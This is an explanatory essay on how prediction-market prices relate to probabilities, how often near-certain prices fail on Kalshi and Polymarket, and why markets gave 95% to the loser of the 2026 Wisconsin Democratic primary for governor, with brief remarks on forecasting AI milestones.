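# Confident consensus collapses in forecasting markets and what they imply for AI milestone predictions

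## What does a price of 95% mean, and what counts as a collapse?

On a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events, such as who wins an election, whether a central bank cuts interest rates, or whether a company releases a product by a certain date. Their trades set a price for each contract, which readers treat as a probability. Economists have studied such markets since the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange for election contracts, opened in 1988. The largest now handle billions of dollars a month, and newspapers quote their prices alongside polls. Other websites collect forecasts from volunteers, without any trading, and publish a pooled percentage that looks much the same. Both kinds of site sometimes show 90% or 95% for an outcome that then fails to happen, and how surprising that is depends on what the percentage means.

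### One contract, bought at 95 cents

Traders on these exchanges buy and sell event contracts, which pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract on "Will the company release its new model by 30 June?" trades at 95 cents, and a trader buys 100 "yes" contracts for $95. She gains $5 if the release comes in time and loses her $95 if it does not. One loss cancels nineteen wins, so the trade breaks even only if "yes" happens 95% of the time. The price can be read as a probability because traders expect to profit by buying if they think the true chance is higher than the price implies, and by selling if they think it is lower.

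Every buyer of "yes" needs a buyer of "no" on the other side. Kalshi's *How are prices determined*, a help page from the largest American exchange, gives the example of a product launch in which one person buys "yes" at 70 cents, another buys "no" at 30 cents, and the winner takes the combined dollar. When "yes" trades at 95 cents, the buyer of "no" pays 5 cents for a chance at a dollar. Prices run from 1 cent to 99 cents, as Robinhood's *How event contracts work* explains, so nobody can buy or sell at full certainty. Fees matter most near the top of that range. A fee of 2 cents a contract would cut the possible gain on a 95-cent "yes" from 5 cents to 3 and raise the break-even probability to 97%.

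The displayed price may also differ from any price a trader can get. Polymarket, the other large exchange, shows the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell, or the last trade price if the gap exceeds 10 cents. With buyers at 91 cents and sellers at 99, the site would show 95%, but a new buyer would pay 99 cents. The percentage also doesn't show market depth, the amount of money needed to move the price by a given number of points.

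### Whose probability is it?

The break-even argument covers one trader and does not settle what the price means when thousands of traders disagree, a question economists argued about in the mid-2000s. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, pointed out that nobody had derived the link between price and probability, and worked out a simple case. He assumed that traders care only about expected profit, so each stakes a whole budget on whichever side looks underpriced, and that budgets are unrelated to opinions. Supply then equals demand only when the price matches the share of traders whose estimate is above it, so at 95 cents, 95% of traders think the chance is better than 95%.

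The average estimate, however, could fall anywhere in a range. Manski showed that for a price *p* it lies between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². At 95 cents, the average is lowest when 95% of traders put the probability just above 0.95 and the other 5% think the event impossible, which gives 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. It is highest when 95% are sure of the event and the rest put the probability just below 0.95, which gives 99.75%. At 50 cents the same formula allows anything from 25% to 75%, so the range for the average belief is much narrower at extreme prices than at middling ones.

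Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that real traders rarely bet everything they have. If traders have logarithmic utility, a standard model of caution in which an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more, each stakes an amount proportional to the gap between belief and price. The price then equals the average belief, or the wealth-weighted average if rich and poor traders hold different opinions. For other plausible attitudes to risk and moderately spread opinions, they found that the price differed from the average belief by about a percentage point. The gap was widest for near-certain contracts, which trade near 0 or 1 dollar. Bold traders push prices toward 50 cents, so that a price of 95 cents understates the average belief, while very cautious traders push prices away from 50 cents. The first effect produces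 the favourite–longshot bias, the tendency of bets on unlikely outcomes to return less than bets on likely ones.

*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, treats Manski's argument as something of a red herring. Advocates of these markets had claimed that the price predicts well, which is different from claiming that it averages traders' opinions, and Manski had offered no other way of combining opinions that predicted better. The post is right that predictive accuracy is the question that matters. If all the traders have read the same mistaken poll, the price can average their beliefs perfectly and still be badly wrong about the event, and only the record of past prices and outcomes can reveal that.

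### Exchanges, play money and pooled forecasts

Two real-money exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, handled 93.3% of trading across 40 venues over 30 days in 2026, or $13.87 billion of $14.87 billion, according to *Two Prediction Markets Shut Down Hours Apart* from the cryptocurrency news site The Defiant. Kalshi operates under the US commodities regulator and certifies new contracts to it, as in its *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2022) for "Will student debt be forgiven?". Polymarket settles its trades on a blockchain. Little of the money on either exchange is bet on public questions. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) found that sports made up roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume, while sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections made up over 80% of Polymarket's. Questions about which laboratory would have the top AI model on a given date had drawn about $25 million.

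Manifold works like an exchange but runs on play money. Each new user receives 1,000 mana, a currency which users can't convert to cash. Any user can open a market, and the person who opens it normally decides how it resolves. The company tried a version with cash prizes and dropped it, then told its investors that it planned to become the leading platform for AI forecasting. Many small questions about AI exist only on Manifold.

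Metaculus has no trading. Its *Less Noise, More Truth* states that Metaculus is "not a prediction market". Users enter a probability, stake nothing, and earn points for accuracy. The headline figure, the Community Prediction, is a median of those forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones, so it can be 95% even when a large minority disagrees. If sixty forecasters out of a hundred enter 95% and forty enter 40%, the unweighted median is 95%, while the average is 73%. On an exchange, those forty could sell at 95 cents, far above what they think the contract is worth, and the price would probably fall.

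None of this proves that money makes forecasts better. The *Asterisk* analysis could not compare the real-money exchanges with Manifold and Metaculus because too few of their questions overlap. Its author was once Metaculus's chief technology officer and now runs an AI forecasting company.

### What settles a question, and by when

Every question comes with resolution rules, the written conditions under which it settles as "yes" or "no". On Polymarket, the rules name a source for the outcome, an end date and how awkward cases will be treated, and the company warns traders that the rules, not the market's title, determine the result. Anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and the proposal stands if nobody objects within two hours. If there are repeated objections, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the outcome, and the whole dispute takes four to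 six days. Kalshi decides outcomes itself, applying the contract's terms to a source named in advance, as its *Market Outcomes* explains. So a price of 95% is the chance that the rules will yield a "yes", which may differ from the chance of the event a reader has in mind.

Questions about timing often come as a deadline ladder, a set of contracts on the same event with successive dates. The format was in use by late 2002, when the betting site Tradesports sold "Saddam Securities", which paid out if Saddam Hussein was no longer leading Iraq by a specified date. Manski reports that the June 2003 contract was priced at 75 cents in October 2002. Baghdad fell in April 2003, so the June contract paid in full and any contract dated before April paid nothing.

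The contracts in a ladder give more information together than separately. Suppose "released by 30 April" trades at 20 cents, "by 31 May" at 60 and "by 30 June" at 93. Subtracting each price from the next implies a 40% chance of release in May and 33% in June, which leaves 7% for a later release or none. Counting failed contracts can overstate the number of surprises. If the May contract had traded at 91 and the June contract at 97, a delay into July would make both fail, and the tally would count one surprise twice.

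A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve "yes" on any day before then, but "no" only once the deadline has passed. The terms of one Kalshi contract, for example, move its expiry forward if the event occurs. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the difference with a question about whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Each day without the event should therefore lower the "yes" price slightly. If a contract stays at 93 cents as its deadline approaches, the implied chance of the event happening on each remaining day keeps rising.

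### Scoring a confident forecast

A market is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the outcomes happen, so outcomes priced at 95% should happen about 95% of the time. A single event is not enough to test this. In a perfectly calibrated market, about 50 of every 1,000 contracts priced at 95 cents would fail. Checking whether real markets do as well requires taking prices at a fixed time before settlement, because prices drift toward 0 or 100 as the answer becomes obvious. *Asterisk* took prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement.

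The usual measure of accuracy comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to misreport their real estimates. In its common modern form, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

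- A 95% forecast that fails scores (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025. Had the event happened, the score would have been 0.0025.
- A 75% forecast that fails scores (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625, against 0.0625 if the event had happened.

Brier's original version adds up the gaps for both "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2 and doubles all of these figures.

Under the Brier score, the penalty for the failed 95% forecast is 1.6 times the penalty for the failed 75% one. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which raises the ratio to about 2.2. The logarithmic penalty keeps growing as confidence rises. A wrong forecast of 99% scores −4.6, and a wrong 99.9% scores −6.9. Overconfidence can be hard to see in an average Brier score. Someone who says 95% about events that happen only 75% of the time averages about 0.23, which is worse than the 0.19 they would get by saying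 75% but still better than the 0.25 anyone gets by saying 50% every time. Comparing forecasts with how often the events happened reveals the overconfidence. Brier did this for 85 rain forecasts and found that when forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained about half the time.

### Near-certain prices, strong favourites and collapses

A near-certain outcome is one with a market price or crowd forecast of 90% or more, and a strong favourite is one between 70% and 89%. A collapse occurs when a near-certain outcome fails to happen, or when its price falls below 50% before the question closes. If either happens to a strong favourite, it counts as the failure of a strong favourite, not a collapse. The 90% line is a convention, and the Brier penalty barely changes across it (0.79 for a failure from 89%, 0.81 from 90%). The distinction is useful because people call both kinds of event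 a "shock", though a price of 75% implies a one in four chance that the outcome won't happen.

Because the definition includes price falls, some collapses end with the favoured outcome happening after all, even in a perfectly calibrated market. Suppose a fair price starts at 95 cents and moves in small steps until it reaches either 50 or 100. A fair price has no expected drift, so the chance *x* of reaching 50 first must satisfy 50*x* + 100(1 − *x*) = 95, which makes *x* 10%. Half of the contracts that reach 50 then recover and pay out. If bad news instead arrives all at once, the price falls straight past 50 to near zero, and only the 5% of contracts that fail count as collapses. So 5% to 10% of contracts priced at 95 cents should collapse without any mispricing.

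The near-certain outcome is often "no". A "yes" price of 3 cents is a 97% forecast that something will not happen, and it can fail like any other. One of Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 questions in 2021 asked whether German cases would exceed 35,000 in the week ending 28 December. According to *Asterisk*, "yes" stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and the question resolved "yes". The Brier penalty on that 97% "no" was 0.94, larger than for a failed 95% "yes". People tend to miss these collapses because a line near the bottom of a chart looks like an absence of opinion. They matter for technology forecasts, where the confident view is often that something will not arrive by the stated date.

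Classifying a case requires the peak price of the outcome that failed, its price just before the result, and the platform. The peak alone is misleading because it is picked in hindsight and may have lasted only a minute. The last price alone misses markets where the price stayed near certainty for months and fell the night before the result. A failed outcome that peaked at 96% and closed at 60% is a collapse that traders partly saw coming, while one that never passed 78% is a beaten favourite. The platform matters because 95% may be a price backed by millions of dollars, a play-money bet in mana, or the median forecast of a few dozen volunteers.

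## How often do near-certain prices fail?

In a perfectly calibrated market, one in twenty outcomes priced at 95% fails. On Kalshi and Polymarket, the rate seems to have been a little lower, because outcomes priced at 90 cents or more have usually won slightly more often than their prices implied. *The knowability of the future*, a preprint with the broadest count, covers about a million resolved contracts from four platforms and twelve subject areas and found market probabilities highly calibrated overall. However, favourites in daily temperature markets have failed markedly more often than their prices implied, which such a broad average can hide.

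### What buyers at 90 cents or more got back

The simplest test of near-certain prices is whether buying at them is profitable on average before fees. If it is, the outcomes happened more often than the prices implied.

In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) compared the purchase price with the final payout for 588 million Polymarket trades made between November 2022 and March 2026, as if every buyer had held to the end. Purchases at 90 cents or more came to $9.66 billion, or 43% of the money spent in markets that had resolved. They returned 0.83% before fees (95% confidence interval 0.60% to 1.07%), and the outcomes won about 0.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Purchases at 95 cents or more returned 0.56%.

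Much of that money was bet very late. Dividing the 0.82-point gap by the 0.83% return gives an average purchase price of 98 or 99 cents, and a trader who pays 99 cents for the winner of a match that is nearly over has forecast very little. The gain does not depend on those trades, though. Excluding purchases at 99 cents and above raised the return on the remaining near-certain money to 1.7%. Weighting every contract equally, instead of by the money bet on it, gave a smaller gain of about 0.3%. With equal weighting, buyers who posted their own offer and waited gained 0.64%, while those who accepted a seller's price lost 0.46%.

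Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, dealt with the timing problem on Kalshi by taking one price a day. For 46,282 contracts that closed between 2021 and April 2025, they recorded the last traded price and then the price at 24-hour intervals, going back up to ten days. They left out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading and markets open for less than a day. This gave 156,986 "yes" prices, each with a matching "no" price, and a third of the combined total stood at 90 cents or more. They then fitted a straight line to the gap between outcome and price, measured in cents:

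gap = −1.736 + 0.034 × price

At 95 cents the line gives a gap of about +1.5 points, so a 95-cent "yes" won roughly 96.5% of the time. At 5 cents the gap is −1.6 points, so a 5-cent "yes" won about 3.4% of the time and the opposing 95-cent "no" won about 96.6%. Out of 200 contracts at 95 cents, about seven would fail, compared with the ten that the price implies.

If a 95-cent contract is underpriced by 1.5 cents, its buyers gain an average of 1.6% before fees, while buyers of a 5-cent contract overpriced by the same amount lose nearly a third of their stake. Returns on Kalshi show this favourite–longshot bias. Buyers who paid less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money after fees, while buyers above 50 cents made small gains. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a model where traders disagree moderately and their average belief is about 9% of the way from the truth toward 50%,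 so an event with a true chance of 5% looks to the average trader like a 9% chance. They suggest that traders may not have bet the bias away because the markets are small, the bets are risky and the pattern was not widely known.

The bias appeared in every year of the Kalshi data and in both the most and least heavily traded fifths of contracts, but its size varied. The line fitted to 2024 prices implies that a 95-cent "yes" won almost 98% of the time, while the line for the first four months of 2025 implies 95.1%, almost exactly the 95% implied by the price. The 2025 estimate is imprecise, but it is a reason not to assume that near-certain prices are too low.

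Prices nearer the middle missed the actual win rate by more. On Polymarket, contracts bought at around 60 cents won about 7 points more often than the price implied, and those bought at around 35 cents won about 6 points less often. At 95 cents and above, the error ran from 1.1 points down to 0.1. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of markets on whether people will achieve their own goals, reports a similar pattern with a different cause. When these markets stood at 50%, the person succeeded only 39% of the time. In markets at the same price that other people had opened on outside events, the event happened 47% of the time. Both kinds of market were close to calibrated near 0% and 100%.

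### The same price means different things in different subjects

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, asked whether a price of, say, 70 cents carries the same probability in politics as in sport, and a month before the result as an hour before. He used 353 million trades in 429,000 yes-or-no contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. For each subject and each span of time before closing, he fitted a recalibration formula:

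logit(P) = a + b·logit(p)

Here *p* is the market price, *P* is how often the outcome happened at that price, and logit(x) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(x / (1 − x)). The intercept *a* shifts every forecast toward "yes" or "no". The slope *b* moves forecasts away from 50% or toward it. If *a* is zero and *b* is 1, prices match frequencies. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, so favourites win more often than their prices imply, and a slope below 1 means that prices are too extreme.

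With *a* at zero, the formula raises the odds to the power *b*. A price of 70 cents means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. For political contracts between two days and a week from closing, Le's slope *b* was 1.83, which turns those odds into about 4.7 to 1, or a probability of about 83%. So political favourites priced at 70 cents in that period have won about 83% of the time.

The slopes on Kalshi, for five of the nine time spans that Le measured, were as follows.

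| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours | 2 days–1 week | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

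The differences matter for confident prices. If the intercept is again zero, a political contract priced at 90 cents a week out should fail about 2% of the time, and a weather contract priced at 90 cents in its last hour should fail about 18%.

The slopes are least informative about the most confident prices, because Le dropped every trade below 5 or above 95 cents, where a one-cent step distorts the logit scale. They also don't cover technology. Le sorted Kalshi's contracts into the six subjects in the table, and on Polymarket he compared only sports, cryptocurrency and politics. Polymarket's technology launches fell into an "Other" group, which made up 42.5% of the markets. Slopes from other subjects can't fill this gap, because Le's predictions were poor when he tried to predict one subject's slopes from the rest.

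The finding for politics holds up best, since Polymarket's political contracts also had a high average slope, 1.45. But the Kalshi figures may overstate the bias. Bürgi and colleagues fitted a line to Kalshi's political contracts and found a bias that was weaker than in most subjects and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Weighting probably explains much of the difference. Le weights each trade by its size, and large political trades on Kalshi took place at especially underconfident prices. When he counted every trade equally, his political slopes fell by 0.33 on average. Bürgi and colleagues counted each contract once a day, regardless of trading volume.

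Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, followed 2,189 markets in ten cities from December 2025 to July 2026. In each market, traders bet on which of several ranges would contain the day's maximum temperature. Six hours before the temperature peaked, ranges priced between 75 and 95 cents won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. Qiu and Qiu then tested betting against these favourites in the July markets, which they had kept out of the earlier analysis. Buying "no" in the last twelve hours won 20.7% of the time and returned 51% after fees. The test covered 184 trades, so the confidence interval for the return was wide, from 2% to 103%, and it ignored the gap between buying and selling prices.

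Their favourites were mostly strong ones priced below 90 cents. Across all of Polymarket's weather contracts, purchases at 90 cents or more made a profit of 0.5%, counting each contract equally, so the overconfidence seems to be mainly at prices of 70 to 89 cents. Le suspects that traders overreact to new forecasts, so that a forecast of a storm tomorrow moves the price further than past storms would justify. Sports prices, by contrast, are underconfident near the end. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that Kalshi's sports contracts were well calibrated in the middle of their lives. In the last ten minutes, favourites won more often than their prices implied, and the curve of outcomes against prices looked something like a step.

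The Polymarket study by Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe is the only one that treats technology as a separate category. Its "Tech" group includes 3,455 resolved contracts with at least one purchase at 90 cents or more. Those purchases earned 0.82% when contracts are weighted equally and 0.85% when all the money is pooled, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. Purchases below 10 cents lost about a fifth of the money by either measure, though the confidence interval for the pooled loss includes zero. So near-certain prices in technology have been at least as reliable as those on the rest of the platform.

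That is the closest thing to a base rate for AI contracts, but it is rough. The category drew $260 million, about 1% of the spending in the sample, and has no separate entry for AI. Its returns are also not split by time left, so the same average includes a 95-cent price on a model release three weeks away and a 99-cent price after the company has announced the launch.

### Two hundred contracts at 95%

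Suppose 200 contracts on unrelated events all stood at 95% a week before settlement. If the prices were right, we would expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 failures. The standard deviation, which measures how far luck usually moves the count, is √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3. About three in four such batches would have between 7 and 13 failures, and 97 in 100 would have between 4 and 16. Luck would produce 20 or more failures in only about one batch in 400, so a count of 20 would be good evidence of overconfidence. If contracts at 95% really won only 85% of the time, the batch would have about 30 failures, with a standard deviation of about 5.

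The arithmetic assumes that the events are independent, but contracts in a deadline ladder are not, since one delay can make several of them fail. Suppose the 200 contracts came from 50 ladders with four deadlines each, and any release that slipped missed all four. The expected number of failures is still 10, but failures now come in groups of four, and the standard deviation doubles to about 6. Twenty or more failures would mean five or more late releases out of 50, which happens by luck in about one batch in ten. That count is therefore unremarkable here, though it would be strong evidence against the prices if the events were independent. Real ladders fall somewhere in between, because a release with a short delay can still meet the later deadlines.

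An event that comes early does the same to confident bets on "no". A week before the US struck Iran on 28 February 2026, Polymarket had 25 open contracts on whether a strike would happen by various dates (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026, *Whether Is Not When*). The strike settled 18 of them as "yes", though only eight of those had been priced above 50 cents. The contract for 28 February was at 20 cents, which implied an 80% chance of "no", while the one for 31 December was at 75 cents. Traders thought a strike likely but misjudged the date, and a tally of contracts would count that one mistake as ten wrong calls.

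Fan and colleagues also separated the two questions that a deadline contract combines, whether the event will happen and when. They treated 338 ladders of geopolitical contracts as forecasts of a date and scored each part. Only about one eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing. If the same holds for product launches, a 95% price on an early deadline depends on timing, the part of the forecast that traders are worst at.

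The way contracts are grouped can reverse a result as well as obscure it. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe counted every contract equally, purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3%. When they combined the contracts listed under each event, such as the candidates in one election, and counted every event equally, the same purchases gained 4.1%. Events with many contracts had produced most of the losses, and the first method counted each of those events many times. Purchases at 90 cents or more gained under both methods, by 0.28% under the first and 0.39% under the second.

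The problem is just as serious for studies with hundreds of millions of trades, because thousands of those trades may be in one contract and all depend on the same outcome. When Le treated each event as a single cluster to account for this, the uncertainty in his slopes grew roughly fiftyfold. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, that is like dividing the number of trades by 2,500. About half of the variation between slopes then looked like noise, though politics and weather still stood out.

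A low failure rate is also weak evidence that a market warns of surprises. In March 2025 Polymarket reported 90.4% accuracy a month before settlement, counting a market as correct if its price was on the right side of 50 cents. But 74% of the platform's settled yes-or-no markets ended in "no", so always answering "no" would have been about 74% accurate. Fan and colleagues looked instead at events that did happen. One day before the first news report, prices were at 50 cents or more for only 56% of 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, compared with all 51 scheduled central-bank decisions. The market can still be well calibrated. If events priced at 3 cents happen 3% of the time, the prices are right on average, even though they gave no warning of the events that happened. Anyone who treats a 97% "no" as a promise that something will not arrive by a certain date will be wrong in the cases where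 a warning would have been most useful.

### How much one failure proves

The strength of the evidence from one collapse can be measured if there is a specific alternative to the claim that the price was right. Suppose the alternative is that prices are overconfident, and outcomes priced at 95% happen only 85% of the time. A failure has a 5% chance if the prices are right and a 15% chance if the alternative is true, so one failure triples the odds on the alternative. Someone who thought the two equally likely should now put 75% on the alternative, and someone who started at 10% should move to 25%.

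Each win is weak evidence in the other direction. It has a 95% chance under one hypothesis and 85% under its rival, so it cuts the odds on the rival by about a tenth, and ten wins almost exactly cancel one failure. A reader who learns of a collapse therefore can't infer much about overconfidence without knowing how many similar contracts paid out as expected.

Lists of famous failures leave out the near-certain contracts that settled as expected. Polymarket's record up to March 2026 contains 442,723 resolved contracts with at least one purchase at 90 cents or more. If the losing side had reached that price in just 1% of them, there would be more than 4,000 collapses to write about. News stories cover the 2026 Wisconsin primary, where markets had given the eventual loser a 95% chance, but seldom a 95% favourite who won. Famous failures help explain how confident prices go wrong but are almost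 useless for estimating how often they do. A reliable estimate needs a rule for selecting contracts that is fixed in advance. For example, the rule could include every contract on a subject that stood at 90% or more seven days before settlement, whether or not the favoured outcome happened, and count each ladder of related contracts once.

Scott Alexander argued that one outcome barely tests a forecast in his Astral Codex Ten post *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*. Just before the 2024 US presidential election, Polymarket gave Donald Trump about a 60% chance and Metaculus about 50%. Alexander had been 90% confident that Metaculus was more accurate. He calculated that Trump's win, which many people took as vindicating Polymarket, should lower his confidence only to 88%, because the win was 1.2 times as likely under Polymarket's forecast as under Metaculus's. He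 compared this to testing a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should still give the fair coin a 29% chance after five heads in a row.

His arithmetic is right, but his argument depends on the two forecasts being close. In 2016, statistical models gave Hillary Clinton anything from a 72% to a 99% chance of winning. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) warns against judging such models by the result, which is sensible advice for most comparisons between them. Yet Trump's victory was 28 times as likely under the 72% forecast as under the 99% one, which is strong evidence from a single event. In markets too, the excuse that unlikely things sometimes happen gets weaker as the price gets more extreme. If a 99% price fails, the odds favoring a rival 85% forecast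 over it rise fifteenfold, compared with threefold if a 95% price fails.

Another reply to Alexander is that if markets on a subject have been miscalibrated in a stable way, that record is evidence about a price before the event takes place. Alexander himself relied partly on the record from the 2022 elections for his 90%, because every non-money forecaster he compared had beaten every real-money market. But applying Le's average slope of 1.45 for political markets on Polymarket to a price of 60 cents gives about 64%, so the market would have been too cautious about Trump, whereas Alexander thought its price was about ten cents too high.

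That reply is weaker than it looks for political markets, because Le's data include the 2024 election. Electoral College contracts had some of the highest slopes in his sample, and a correction learned partly from Trump's victory can't count as independent evidence that the market underrated him. Le leaves open whether the patterns last, and the weaker bias on Kalshi in early 2025 is a reason to doubt that they do. The reply is strongest for temperature markets, where each city has a new result every day and, across many separate days, favourites in the last hours have failed more often than their prices implied. A trader who sees an 85-cent favourite in those hours has good reason to value it below 85 cents before the result is known.

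Forecasts about AI have the shortest record. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* looked at 64 yes-or-no questions on AI and found an average Brier score of 0.207, better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Its calibration chart looked roughly like that of a well-calibrated crowd, but 64 questions were too few to establish whether the forecasts were well calibrated.

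## Why did markets give 95% to the loser of the 2026 Wisconsin primary?

Calibration studies measure how often confident prices fail, but explaining why they fail requires looking at individual cases. The best-documented recent collapse is the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin on 11 August 2026. Francesca Hong, a state legislator and democratic socialist, began the day at about 95% on Kalshi and 96% on Polymarket, as Evans reported in *Prediction Markets Miss Again as Crowley Upsets Hong* (2026). David Crowley, the county executive of Milwaukee County, beat her by 39.81% to 39.34%, a margin of roughly 3,700 votes out of about 792,000.

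According to Talking Points Memo's *‘Prediction’ Markets Get Trounced in Hong’s Defeat* (2026), Hong's price stayed close to certainty on both exchanges until the first results came in, then collapsed.

### Half the vote was unclaimed

Between 22 and 27 July, Marquette Law School polled 407 people who planned to vote in the primary or had already voted. Hong had 38%, the former lieutenant governor Mandela Barnes had 16%, Crowley had 7%, and 34% were undecided. Barnes withdrew on 30 July, twelve days before the vote. His supporters and the undecided voters made up 50% of the sample, so half of the primary electorate then had no candidate.

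Crowley finished 32.8 points above his poll figure, which is about two thirds of the half of voters who had not yet chosen a candidate. Hong finished 1.3 points above hers, and other names on the ballot took the rest. This calculation assumes that voters who had already chosen did not switch, but Marquette Law School's *A Look at 2026 Primary Polling in Wisconsin* (2026) also concludes that most late deciders went to Crowley and very few to Hong.

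Crowley's 7% was low partly because he had only just re-entered the race. He had left on 8 July and endorsed the lieutenant governor, Sara Rodriguez. She fired her campaign manager on 14 July over errors in a finance report and withdrew on 17 July, and Crowley returned the next day with the endorsement of the outgoing governor, Tony Evers, according to the timeline in FOX6's *Marquette poll*. More than 85% of Democrats approved of Evers's work as governor. But when Marquette polled primary voters a few days later, only 62% had heard about the endorsement, and 36% said it made them more likely to back Crowley, as NBC 26's *New Marquette poll shows Hong extending lead in Wisconsin’s Democratic primary* reported.

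The same survey contained other warnings. In Marquette Law School (2026), Hong had the support of 66% of voters under 30 but 14% of those aged 60 and over. In the older group, 46% were undecided and 24% backed Barnes, so 70% would soon need to choose a candidate. Older voters also said they were more likely to vote. In an earlier July poll, 80% of primary voters said it was extremely or very important to pick someone who could win in November, and Hong trailed the Republican, Tom Tiffany, by 3 points while Barnes led him by 4.

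Hong's low share of second choices was a weaker warning than it looks. When Marquette Law School (2026) asked voters with a first choice to name a second, only 8% named Hong, against 13% for Crowley and 20% for Barnes. But more than half of the people answering had already named Hong as their first choice, so they could not name her again. About one in five of the others named her.

Marquette argues that its poll was not wrong, because the sample had the usual mix of ages and ideologies and Hong's 38% was almost exactly her final share. That defence is weaker for the poll's other figure. Marquette Law School's *Marquette Law Poll finds expanded support for Hong in Democratic primary* (2026) reported that Hong rose to 46% when interviewers pressed undecided voters to say which way they leaned, which was almost 7 points above her final share. The table compares both figures with a later survey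 by another pollster, State Navigate.

| Share of vote (%) | Marquette, 22–27 July | Same poll, with leaners | State Navigate, 3–6 August | Result, 11 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong | 38 | 46 | 44 | 39.3 |
| Crowley | 7 | 11 | 24 | 39.8 |
| Other candidates | 20 | 29 | 16 | 20.9 |
| Undecided | 34 | 14 | 16 (includes withdrawn candidates) | – |

Pressing voters for an answer cut the undecided share from 34% to 14%. Many of the voters who then named a candidate had hardly made up their minds, but in the published percentages a voter who leaned toward Hong counted the same as one who had supported her for a year.

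### From 44% of the vote to a 96% chance

A candidate with 44% support can be a near-certain winner in Wisconsin because the state holds no runoff, so whoever gets the most votes is nominated, and a 20-point lead over a divided field rarely disappears in a week. Hari (2026) made this argument in *Wisconsin Governor Primary Odds*, written for a fantasy-sports site on the day of the vote, when about 5 million contracts had traded on Kalshi. Hari also calculated that adding all the supporters of the two other active candidates to Crowley's 24% would give Crowley only 40%, still short of Hong's 44%. Large numbers of absentee voters had also already sent in their ballots, so a late swing could not change their votes.

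His calculation kept Hong fixed at 44%, but she fell to 39%. The other candidates finished with a combined 21%, more than in the poll, so Crowley didn't need their voters either. Crowley gained about as many points as State Navigate had recorded as undecided or backing a candidate who had withdrawn.

Hari also thought the withdrawals were good for Hong because the departing candidates' support had scattered. This seems to me the central mistake in the bullish case, and it was avoidable.

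The 44% looked like enough only because the opposition was divided, and each withdrawal made it less so. By August the opposition had one main candidate, backed by the governor.

If the gap between the last polled lead and the final one follows a bell curve centred on zero, a 20-point lead wins 95% of the time when the curve's standard deviation is about 12 points. Random sampling in a survey of State Navigate's size accounts for only about 2 points, so a price of 95% already left a lot of room for voters to shift and for polls to be biased. With a standard deviation of 16 points, the chance of winning drops to 89%, and at 20 points it is 84%.

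The polls gave reasons to prefer the larger figures. Hong had gained 12 points in Marquette's polls within two weeks, and Crowley had gone from 7% to 24% in about ten days, though in surveys by different pollsters. But Crowley's surge had little precedent. John Johnson of Marquette, replying to a reader's comment on the school's review, wrote that he had never seen a candidate do such a thing. A price between 85% and 90% would have been more defensible than 95%, although that is easy to say after the result.

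### Polls, prices and commentary drew on the same evidence

In the last week of the race, the polls, the prices and the commentary agreed. Talking Points Memo reported that Hong led by at least 20 points in every recent poll, and even a poll for Crowley's own campaign had him far behind. But the traders had read those polls, and commentators cited them to explain the price. Hari was right that "the market is not disagreeing with the polls", but that was a reason to give the price little weight as a second opinion.

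Agreement between sources makes a forecast more reliable only when their errors are at least partly independent. Suppose four polls each show a 20-point lead with a standard deviation of 12 points. If their errors are independent, averaging the polls halves the standard deviation to 6 and raises the leader's chance of winning from 95% to more than 99.9%. If they all share the same error, the chance stays at 95%. Voters who decide after the interviews end cause a shared error, because every pollster questions them too early. Betting money doesn't remove the problem, and it may reflect few separate opinions. According to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026), 1% of wallets accounted for 68% of midterm betting on Polymarket.

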